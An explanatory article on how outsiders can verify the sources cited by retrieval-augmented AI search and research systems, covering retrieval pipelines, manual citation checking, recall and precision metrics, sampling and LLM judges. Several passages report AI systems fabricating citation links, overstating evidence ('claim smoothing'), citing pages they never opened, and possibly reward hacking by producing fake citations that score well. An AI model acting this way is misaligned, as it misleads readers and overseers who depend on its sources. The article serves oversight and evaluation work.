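# Verifying the sources that retrieval-augmented AI systems cite, without access to the full corpus

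## What an overseer can see of a system that retrieves and cites

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives documents from a search before it writes an answer, and it cites some of them. Without a search, the model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training, which goes out of date and gives readers no sources to look up. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates this way in its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users by June 2026, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

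An overseer here is anyone who must judge the system's answers without having built or run it, such as a regulator, a hospital that has bought the system, or an ordinary reader with a decision to make. The overseer sees the answer and its citations, but usually cannot see the collection of documents behind them or most of the process that selected documents from it.

### From the question to the citations

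Suppose someone asks whether a remedy shortens colds. The system says in five sentences that it does and cites six studies, all of which report a benefit. The corpus (all the documents the system could have retrieved, also called the retrieval pool) holds 30 relevant studies. The overseer does not know that number and could not work it out from the answer.

Before the system takes questions, its operator assembles the corpus and builds an index from it, the data structure that the search runs on. Outsiders can see neither. A document can drop out at this stage for routine technical reasons, and the search can't find a document that isn't in the index. Google, for example, tells website owners that its generative features show only pages that are in its search index and eligible to appear there with a snippet.

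Next, the model turns the user's question into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" and gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The model can also search in rounds. AWS says that the model in Amazon's version gets back titles, web addresses and snippets, then rewords the query and tries again if these aren't enough. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparative research can take ten or more. A language model that chooses its own queries over many steps before it answers is called a search agent. The wording of a query can change which studies come back, for example if the model searches for evidence that the remedy shortens colds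 rather than for trials of the remedy that found no effect.

Developers who build on these services can often see the queries. Microsoft shows them the query sent to its search engine, Bing, and OpenAI's *Web search* says that the record of a search will "usually (but not always)" include the queries. The developer largely decides whether readers of the answer can see the queries too.

The retriever then scores documents against each query and returns the ones with the highest scores. In Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, the default is five results per search and the maximum is 50. At the default, one search could not return all 30 cold studies, however good the scoring. The answer doesn't show which studies ranked just too low to be returned.

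What comes back is the retrieved set, the documents the system was given for this one answer, and here the providers differ a good deal in what they disclose:

- OpenAI offers developers a field that lists every web address the model consulted, often more than it cites.
- Anthropic returns each page's address, title and date of last update, but encrypts the content. In newer versions of its tool the model can also write code that filters the results before reading them, so that the retrieved text and the text the model read are no longer the same thing.
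- Microsoft withholds the raw content of Bing results from developers and users alike. Its newer service for AI agents, Web IQ, hands the retrieved data straight to the developer, according to Microsoft.

An overseer with a list of addresses can open the pages, of course, though a page may have changed since the model read it.

Finally, the model writes the answer and cites some of what it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages in providers' search logs with the pages cited, over about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited roughly ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly everything they visited, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs down to the cited pages. They suspect this mainly because 7%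 of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its own logs, though the model may have cited some of those from memory. The models are old and the ratios have probably changed, but an outsider who receives a "complete" list of sources still has no independent way to confirm that it is complete.

When a developer turns off inline citations in xAI's service, xAI still lists the sources its model encountered during the search but doesn't link them to specific places in the text. An overseer given six studies and five sentences would have to guess which study goes with which sentence.

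It is convenient to have one name for everything that decides which documents of the corpus end up cited: the retriever, the search queries and the writing model together. Call it the selection rule. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, splits it into two factors:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited, given exposed)

A page is exposed if it reaches the stage at which the model could cite it. If one study is exposed in 90% of answers and cited in 20% of those, and another is exposed in 20% and cited in 90% of those, both are cited in 18% of answers. An overseer who asked the question a thousand times and counted citations would see no difference between them, even though the model usually doesn't cite the first study when it is exposed, and the retriever usually doesn't find the second.

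The exposure factor can differ greatly between products. Tannenbaum compared the citations that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity gave for 15 questions on one day in June 2026. On average, two engines shared 0.8% of the addresses that either cited for a question, and in 85% of the comparisons they shared none. Overnight, the overlap between an engine's old and new citations for the same question fell to about a third. The 15 questions were commercial, covered one niche, software for tracking visibility in AI search, and came from a company that monitors such citations. Marketing pages are also fairly interchangeable, so engines would probably agree more when citing clinical trials. Still, the six studies in the cold-remedy answer came from one system on one day, and another system or another day might have produced a different set.

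### Fixed formulas and learned scores

The older kind of retriever uses a keyword index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. A fixed, written formula, usually BM25, then scores each document. BM25 gives a document a higher score the more often the query's words occur in it, counts rare words for more than common ones, and corrects for the document's length. Anyone who has the documents and the formula can recompute a score and see exactly where it came from. The weakness of this method is that it matches words without accounting for synonyms, so a study that uses only the term "acute nasopharyngitis", the medical name for a cold, gets no points for the query word "cold".

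A learned retriever scores documents with a trained neural network. It usually converts each document or passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding, does the same to the query, and scores the document by how close the two lists are. Training on queries paired with suitable documents moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together, so the nasopharyngitis study now has a good chance of being retrieved. Google tells website owners that its AI systems can connect a searcher with a page that does not use the same words. Web IQ also finds content with an embedding model, then uses further models to rank and select passages, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. An overseer has no short formula to read, because the score depends on the network's weights, which in turn depend on training data that outsiders rarely see.

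A source can also be on the same topic as a claim without supporting it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that a search on "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return papers that mention both, whether they demonstrate the effect, refute it or study something else. They argue this from the geometry of embeddings, but keyword matching has the same limitation. Whether a particular learned retriever has further biases needs to be measured.

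### Private, licensed and open corpora

How much an overseer could learn in principle depends on what kind of collection sits behind the answer.

The owner of a private corpus, such as a company's files or a hospital's protocols, can list every document in it, which makes some checks almost mechanical. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which covers a closed collection of heart disease guidelines, distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations conflict with the source material, so a program can check for them against the corpus. Extrinsic ones go beyond the material, and checking them requires wider evidence or an expert. An overseer without access to the collection can run neither check properly, and may be unable to open even the cited documents. An answer can also mix private and public material. According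 to Microsoft, Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants, combines web results with any other active knowledge sources into a single text.

When a corpus is licensed, a contract sets what the system may retrieve. The overseer may be able to buy access to a cited article but will not normally see the contract. Its terms can matter. For example, Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that publishers with new Google deals cannot opt out of AI indexing.

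Nobody can list the whole live web, because pages appear, change and vanish, and crawlers reach only some of them. A search company can list its own index, but outsiders cannot, and they can no longer use ordinary search results as a substitute for it. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, imposed in June 2026, requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google began testing a switch that removes a site from its AI answers without affecting its ranking in ordinary search. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that by 31 August Google was extending the switch to sites worldwide. So an overseer who searches Google for cold studies may find one that AI Overviews had no permission to use. A companion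 CMA rule requires Google to rank businesses fairly, including in AI Overviews, and to give them ways to raise concerns. Neither rule gives an overseer a list of the pages Google could have retrieved for a given answer.

Someone with access to a private corpus could establish the figure of 30 in the example by going through every document, but on the live web that figure could only be an estimate.

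### Four questions and the access they need

"Are the citations good?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

An overseer can check whether a cited source exists, since language models sometimes invent references. Strauss and colleagues found numbered citations in Gemini's answers, and a few in Sonar's, that led to nothing.

A source supports a claim if a reader of the source would accept that it states or implies the claim. For example, a real study of a cold remedy that measured only sore throats would not support a sentence about how long colds last.

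A citation is faithful only if the source supports the claim and influenced the model to make it. Even when the source supports the claim, the model may have written the sentence from parametric memory and found the citation afterwards. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separately measures how often AI search platforms select a page and how far the page seems to shape the answer.

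The cited sources may not fairly represent the relevant evidence in the corpus. Even if a model cites six studies that are real, support its claim, and were used to produce its answer, it could have cherry-picked them from 30 relevant ones.

The table covers these questions at five levels of access. In each of the last three rows, the overseer has the answer, the cited pages and one more thing.

| What the overseer has | Does it exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the answer come from it? | Is the evidence fairly represented? |
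|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | If the source is public | No | No | No |
| Answer and cited pages | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to change the retrieved documents | Yes | Yes | Largely, by experiment | No |
| Retrieval logs | Yes | Yes | Only whether the model received it | Only against what the system retrieved |
| Index or corpus | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within the corpus |

A "yes" means the overseer has the material to settle the question, though doing so may take many hours of reading and some expertise. The "no" entries in the last column are slightly overstated, since an overseer who searches the public literature independently can sometimes estimate what is missing.

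Rasheed and colleagues note that the logs of AI research agents record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but not which piece of evidence supports which claim. Logs are also scarce. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. An outsider can use the code to see how a system searches in general, but needs a trace to see what it found in a particular run.

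Someone with full access can check much more. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating language models, includes seven checks for regulated settings such as banking. The checks use a dated snapshot of the corpus, a test case that specifies which documents would be enough to answer the question, and a trace of what the system retrieved. They measure, among other things, whether the system found a complete set of the evidence and kept it in the model's context, and whether the documents were current on the day of the decision. Each check returns either a score or "unknown". For the cold-remedy answer, an overseer who has only the six studies would have to enter "unknown" for the completeness of the evidence, even if all six are flawless.

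## Checking by hand that each source exists and supports its claim

An overseer who has only the answer and the cited pages can establish whether the six studies on colds exist and whether they support the five sentences. The overseer needs a web browser, patience and enough medical knowledge to read a trial report. The overseer splits the answer into claims, decides which need a source, matches citations to claims, opens each source, saves a dated copy and judges whether it supports the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, worked out most of this procedure when they hired 34 people to check the citations of four early AI search engines.

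### From an answer to a list of claims

Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. Two people will nearly always split an answer into the same sentences, so their results are easy to compare. But a sentence can hold several claims. Suppose one sentence gives the size of the effect, the dose, the patients' ages and the year of the trial, and only the year is wrong. Counting by sentence gives 0 of 1 supported, while counting by claim gives 3 of 4. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing legal answers, counts by claim. Splitting more finely usually makes a system look better, so percentages from audits that split differently aren't comparable.

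Each claim also has to make sense by itself. "It works best early on" in the cold answer presumably means that the remedy shortens colds more if the patient starts it soon after the first symptoms. Liu and colleagues told their annotators to work out such meanings from the question and the rest of the answer, ignoring the citations. Otherwise, a checker may be tempted to take a vague sentence to mean whatever the source shows. Some claims stay unclear even then. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged 80 claims from AI research tools and often found those from one tool, Elicit, confusing.

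Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the external world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted questions, commands, hypotheticals and the system's statements about itself. An overseer with limited time could reasonably check only the claims that a decision depends on, such as the size of the benefit and the side effects, but should choose them before opening any sources.

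Claims of absence are hard to check against a source. "No trial has found serious side effects" may be true even if no document states it, and *GANDR* lists such claims as an unsolved edge case. A review article that searched for side effects and found none could support the claim, but six trials that don't mention side effects could not.

The next step is to match citations to claims. Liu and colleagues counted only the citations inside a sentence as belonging to it. This rule is simple, but it penalizes the common practice of grouping citations at the end of a paragraph. If the cold answer had all six citations at the end of its fifth and last sentence, the first four sentences would count as uncited, and only the fifth could pass. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses a more careful rule that treats every link in a passage as a possible source for every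 claim in it. The judge first decides from the link's placement and context whether it is meant for the claim, noting if this is unclear, and then decides whether the source supports the claim.

An overseer can apply both rules and compare the results. If an answer fails the strict rule but passes the generous one, its sources support its claims but the citations are badly placed. The generous rule takes more work, because five claims and six candidate studies make 30 pairs to check instead of six. Checking takes the same extra work when a service lists its sources without linking them to the text.

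### Finding out whether the source exists

When a link leads to an error page, the model may have invented the address, or the page may have existed and since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separated the two cases by looking up failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages. They classed an address as stale if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if it had none. They used a program to request about 23,000 web addresses, taken from answers that ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given to 100 research questions. (Their abstract gives 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269.)

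By this test, the models had fabricated between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited, and between 5% and 18% failed to load because they were either fabricated or stale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated the most, 13.3%, in its deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research agent fabricated only 3.5%, but 10.1% of its addresses failed, so most of its dead links had once been real pages. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, every dead link was fabricated. That would make sense if the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results, but Rao and colleagues could not see inside the systems to confirm it.

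They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that specialists had written in 32 fields, and 8.2% of 168,021 addresses failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4% in mathematics and 17% in healthcare.

Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds. I'd be less sure of the direction.

A real page counts as fabricated if the archive never visited it, and an invented address counts as working if it redirects to a site's home page. An overseer should therefore search for a source's title and authors before concluding that a model invented it. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 their link checker, urlhealth, as a tool, the share of its links that failed fell from 16% to 0.6%. The checker is public, so an overseer can run it too.

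A working link can still lead to the wrong document, and many references have no link. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a reference to a real work as real even if the year or journal is wrong, but counts a real title listed with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

Naboulsi investigated why models fabricate citations. One possible explanation is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. After registering predictions in advance, Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of open-weights models, which answered from memory. Among models with post-training (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer), asking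 for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect. In base models, which lack post-training, the share fell from 9% to under 1% when citations were requested, though these models seldom cited anything.

This is consistent with reward hacking, but a model that simply obeys a request for citations it doesn't have would behave the same way. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure real works, but it increased about as much for famous ones. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The 74% figure doesn't apply to systems that retrieve, since they have real documents to cite. More important for an overseer, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, but not on whether they were real,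 and it scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more. An overseer who counts citations without opening them would make the same mistake.

In the same study, Naboulsi's automatic database lookups of references matched hand-checked labels on only 46% of a sample, mainly because a failed lookup can mean either that the work doesn't exist or that the database doesn't cover it. Academic indexes, for example, don't cover US court opinions.

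The overseer can sort the links that cause trouble as follows:

| What the overseer finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An error page, no archived copy, and no trace of the title elsewhere | The model invented the source | Count it as fabricated |
| An error page, but an archived copy | The page died or moved | Judge the archived copy |
| A page without the cited information | The page changed, or never supported the claim | Compare an archived copy from near the date of the answer |
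| A paywall, login or robot check | The source is probably real | Get access, or record "could not check" |

Paywalls and robot checks are common in the fields where checking matters. In the test on the specialists' questions, sites refused the automatic request for 7–17% of addresses, depending on the model, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the refused addresses in a real browser and found that nearly all the pages existed. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, labels pages that a judge can't open "Error" instead of "Supported" or "Not Supported". Counting these pages separately shows how much they could change the result. If 74 of 100 citations are supported, 16 fail and 10 are behind paywalls, the true share of supported citations is between 74% and 84%.

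Pages can change, so it is worth saving a dated copy of everything, including the answer. If a health agency rewrites its advice on colds next month, an overseer without a copy won't be able to show what the page contained on the day of the check.

### Judging support

Liu and colleagues took their judging question from a 2022 standard by Rashkin and colleagues called "attributable to identified sources". A citation supports a statement if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, [statement]". The judge doesn't have to decide whether the statement is true, so a false statement passes if it accurately repeats a bad study. A correct statement still fails if its citation is irrelevant.

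A source gives full support if it backs all the information in the statement, partial support if it backs some, and no support if it backs none. Liu and colleagues also had a fourth option for sources that both support and refute the statement. For every full or partial verdict, they asked annotators to paste in the fewest sentences from the source that justified it, which the annotators could do for 99.5% of the statements with at least some support. An overseer should do the same, since a second judge can then check a verdict in seconds without rereading the whole trial.

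Sometimes a statement is fully supported only by several sources together. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one citation for each benefit. Each citation gives partial support, so the judge also asks whether the pages would give full support if merged into one. *CompareDR* also allows joint support, but forbids the judge to fill in missing premises. If one study finds that a remedy reduces inflammation and another that inflammation prolongs colds, the two together don't show that the remedy shortens colds, which someone would have to measure.

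Claims are hardest to judge when the source supports only a weaker version of them. A trial might conclude that the remedy may shorten colds by half a day in adults who start it within 24 hours, while the answer might simply be that it shortens colds. A lenient judge would pass this claim, but a strict one would call it partially supported. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* required its researchers to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it. That rule is better for medical answers, because an omitted condition may determine whether the finding applies to the patient.

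Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied this loss of hedges and conditions across whole reports. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of the evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. They saw three recurring patterns, which are easy to imagine in the cold answer:

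- The model combines separate findings into a new one. One study supports the remedy and another supports rest, and the answer promises that the two together work even better.
- It widens the scope, from adults who start treatment early to everyone.
- It closes an open question, with a phrase like "definitively proves".

Singha Roy and colleagues measured smoothing with three language models. One searched all the documents cited in a report for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The third then scored the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 23–32% for two versions of GPT-5.6, 45–60% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

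The exact shares deserve some caution because a human annotator who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. Still, the differences between systems are large, and the study points to a plausible cause. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which often leave out the limitations in the body of a paper. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

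Checking each sentence against its own citation isn't quite enough, because study D might contain a result that undercuts a sentence citing only study C. With six studies, an overseer can feasibly read them all with the whole answer in mind.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues sum up the verdicts in two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is how the cold answer might turn out:

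| Sentence in the answer | Cited studies | What the overseer finds | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remedy shortens colds in adults and children. | A, B | A tested only adults, B only children | Yes, jointly |
| Adults recover about a day sooner. | C | C found this | Yes |
| It works best within 24 hours of the first symptoms. | D | D found this | Yes |
| Side effects are mild. | E | E found this | Yes |
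| It also shortens severe colds. | F | F measured only sore throats | No |

Four of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 4/5 = 80%.

The formula for precision has to deal with studies A and B, which give only partial support. Liu and colleagues count a partial citation if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone:

citation precision = (full citations + partial citations that count) / all citations

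The cold answer has three full citations (C, D and E) and two partial ones that count (A and B), so precision is (3 + 2)/6 = 83%.

If the model had left out study B, the first sentence would lose its support, and study A would no longer count toward precision because it supports that sentence only jointly with B. Recall and precision would both fall to 3/5. If the model had instead kept all six and added ten irrelevant studies, recall would stay at 80% but precision would drop to 5/16, or 31%. An audit needs both numbers because a system could get high recall by citing sources indiscriminately, or high precision by citing sources only for the one sentence it is sure of.

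### What human audits have found

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The questions included real Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The first average is a little misleading because YouChat hardly cited anything, so citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences, compared with 59% to 69% for the other three systems.

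Annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and rated YouChat highest. Bing Chat had the best precision, 89.5%, but the lowest ratings. It often copied text from its sources, which makes citations accurate but doesn't necessarily make answers good. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which its citations fully supported but which didn't answer the question.

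Those engines are no longer current. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a later and larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found a significant issue of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing issue in 31%. Sourcing issues included claims that the cited source didn't support, answers with no direct sources, and attributions that nobody could verify.

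Gemini accounts for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%. The questions may have contributed, since each asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often used phrases like "according to" the broadcaster without linking to it.

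The journalists' examples cover most of the failures an overseer will meet. Three of the assistants invented links, some to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claims. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, so it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

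We can't tell whether AI search got better or worse by comparing the EBU's 31% with the 25.5% of citations that failed in 2023. The EBU counted whole answers rather than individual citations, and an answer with ten citations has ten chances to go wrong. The BBC repeated its own earlier test and found that the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

Newer human audits are smaller. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two systems that answer questions from a small research collection. Two outside annotators each judged 50 cited claims per system. Both annotators found that the sources supported 78% of the first system's claims. For the second system, one annotator found 78% and the other 86%.

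### How many citations to check

An overseer can judge a single answer by checking every citation in it, but judging the system that produced it requires a sample, and small samples tend to be less informative than people expect. Suppose 74 of 100 randomly chosen citations hold up. The standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/100), or about 4.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that in each direction. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 65–82%. Checking 400 citations would narrow this to about 69–78%. In the cold answer, five of the six citations held up, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 44% to 97% for the system as a whole.

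Even if every citation in a sample is good, the system may still produce some bad ones. If 3% of its citations were bad, the chance of drawing 100 good ones in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So an overseer who finds no failures in 100 citations can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 citations without a failure.

These figures assume that each citation is drawn independently. Citations in the same answer often share a problem, for instance when the model answers a different question from the one asked, so 100 citations from ten answers provide less information than 100 citations from 100 answers. Recall also depends on the type of question. In the 2023 audit, it averaged 44% on the essay questions and 66% on Google searches with a short factual answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, so a hospital should sample the questions that its own staff ask.

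### Judges, costs and ordinary readers

Two careful people will sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Annotators in the 2023 audit agreed on 82% of these judgments, and the two in the wiki comparison agreed on 94 of 100 claims. Some of this agreement could be chance, since two people who each passed 80% of citations at random would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Recent audits of citation support have mostly reported a kappa of about 0.8. For claim smoothing it was 0.62, as expected, since deciding whether a claim is too strong is harder than deciding whether a source contains it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which covers misrepresentation in scientific citations, found that the remaining disagreements were mostly about borderline cases.

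Borderline cases can still change the total, which is why the same 50 claims yielded both 78% and 86%. An overseer should have two people judge at least part of the sample independently, and should write down beforehand how to treat claims that the source only partly supports or that leave out the source's hedges.

Judges can agree with each other, or be experts, and still be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) took 30 claims on which an automated checker disagreed with the labels in ExpertQA, a collection of questions and answers from specialists. Other experts judged the claims again, without knowing either verdict, and backed the original label in only 2 cases. These were disputed claims, so most expert labels are surely more accurate than this result suggests. The second group could also use search engines and language models. Still, an expert working quickly from memory may approve a claim because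 it is true, without noticing that the cited source doesn't contain it.

Checking by hand takes more time and money as the answers get longer. In 2023, Liu and colleagues paid a dollar for each short answer judged, which took about four minutes. For *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation mistakes in AI research systems, each annotation task took about ten minutes at $35 an hour. At that rate, 100 citations would take one judge almost 17 hours and cost about $580, and a second judge would double the cost. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked every search step and every claim in 20 research runs, about 8,800 items in all, which took each of them 25 to 50 hours.

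Ordinary readers seem to check very few sources by hand. The EBU suggests that AI answers may be drawing people away from the original sources, and notes that the *Financial Times* reported a 25–30% fall in readers arriving from search. This is only indirect evidence of how often people open citations. In BBC research from the same time, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and people with that much trust have little reason to check.

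## Using language models to check support at scale

Checking by hand is too slow for an overseer monitoring a system that answers thousands of questions a day. A program can fetch each cited page, pass it with the claim to a language model, which researchers call a judge, and record whether the model judges the claim supported. The overseer still needs only the answers and the cited pages, but now also has to know how often the judge accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

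### Entailment classifiers and rubric judges

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would also accept the second. An entailment classifier is a model trained on many labeled pairs of texts to recognize this relation. It takes the cited passage and the claim and returns a score, often just 1 or 0. "Adults who took the remedy recovered a day sooner" entails "The remedy shortens colds in adults", while "Adults who took the remedy had milder sore throats" doesn't entail that claim.

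Most of these classifiers can process only about 512 words at a time, and a web page can run to thousands. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, therefore split pages into chunks of up to 150 words. Chunking can make a page seem not to support a claim when the evidence is spread across chunks, for instance if one gives the size of the benefit and another gives the patients' ages.

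The newer kind of judge is a general-purpose language model given a rubric, or written grading instructions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply much the same "according to" test that Liu and colleagues gave their annotators, with full, partial and no support as the possible answers. A rubric judge can read much longer pages and explain its verdict. An overseer can also make it stricter by rewriting the rubric, for example to fail any claim that omits a hedge from the source.

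Both kinds of judge only compare two texts, so neither can show whether the model used the source when it wrote the claim. A source can also support a claim without being the right one to cite. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for choosing the right source, which identifies the paper a human author cited 68% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

### The ALCE scoring rules

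Current practice largely goes back to ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). They wanted to compute citation recall and precision without human annotators, so they used an entailment classifier that answers yes or no. Suppose the sentence "The remedy shortens colds in adults and children" cites study A on adults, study B on children and study G, which is about something else. ALCE scores it in three steps:

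1. Join the cited passages into one text and ask the classifier whether it entails the sentence. Here it does, so the sentence gets a recall of 1. If it didn't, or if there were no citations, the sentence would get 0, and so would any citations it had.
2. Ask whether each citation entails the sentence alone. Any that does gets a precision of 1. Here none does.
3. Remove each of the other citations in turn and ask whether the rest still entail the sentence. If they do, the citation is redundant and gets 0. If they don't, it gets 1.

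Only A covers adults and only B covers children, so both get 1. A and B still entail the sentence without G, so G gets 0 and precision is 2/3. ALCE then averages recall over all sentences and precision over all citations.

The redundancy test goes wrong when sources overlap. If A2, a second trial on adults, replaces G, the remaining studies still cover everyone without A, so A gets 0. A2 gets 0 for the same reason, although removing both would leave the sentence unsupported. ALCE reports a precision of 1/3, while the rule that Liu and colleagues used for their human audit would give 3/3. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related case, in which one source supports the whole sentence and ALCE marks another as redundant because it supports only half, even though it's a reasonable citation.

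Citation scores are also easy to game. Gao and colleagues found that a system could score almost perfectly by copying the top search result and citing it. They therefore measured fluency and correctness as well.

ALCE's classifier agreed with human annotators on 85% of the recall verdicts and 78% of the precision verdicts. The average scores were much closer, with recall for one set of ChatGPT answers at 75.3% according to the classifier and 74.7% according to the annotators. The classifier's false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out, which an overseer can't rely on with another system.

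### How well judges agree with people

Zhang and colleagues tested seven automatic measures, including a classifier of the kind ALCE uses, on 12,681 human verdicts from the 2023 audit of AI search engines. They rated each measure by how often it scored the better of two citations higher, so guessing would get 50%. The ALCE-style classifier did best overall. It got 93% when one citation gave full support and the other none, but only 82% for full against partial support and 74% for partial support against none. One sentence in the data placed Australia's most humid spot on Macquarie Island, off the coast of Tasmania. The source confirmed the humidity but not the location, and three of the measures gave inconsistent scores.

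Rubric judges can handle partial support in principle, but the first large comparison with people had mixed results. Thakur and colleagues collected almost 11,000 human verdicts on answers from 45 systems as part of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology. When people judged from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label as they did, out of three, 56% of the time. It was also more lenient, finding no support for 18% of citations, compared with 35% for people.

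When people saw GPT-4o's verdict first, their agreement with it rose to 72%. Some of that increase is probably anchoring, so people checking an LLM judge shouldn't see its verdicts before making their own.

However, the original annotators may not have been right. Another person rechecked 537 disputed verdicts and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the annotators, though agreement was low with both (kappa of 0.27 and 0.07, respectively). GPT-4o and the annotators also ranked the 45 systems in much the same order. Even if a judge's percentages are off, it can be useful for comparing systems if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them.

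More recent judges come closer to the level of agreement between humans. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses a GPT-5-mini judge that copies out the passages supporting a sentence. After a program confirms that the passages occur in the input, the model decides whether they entail the sentence. On 50 sentences, with six possible labels, the judge matched the final human label 76% of the time (kappa 0.62), while two human annotators had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. On the smoothing scale that Singha Roy and colleagues used, the judge gave exactly the same score as an annotator on 56% of claims, and two annotators gave the same score on 58%.

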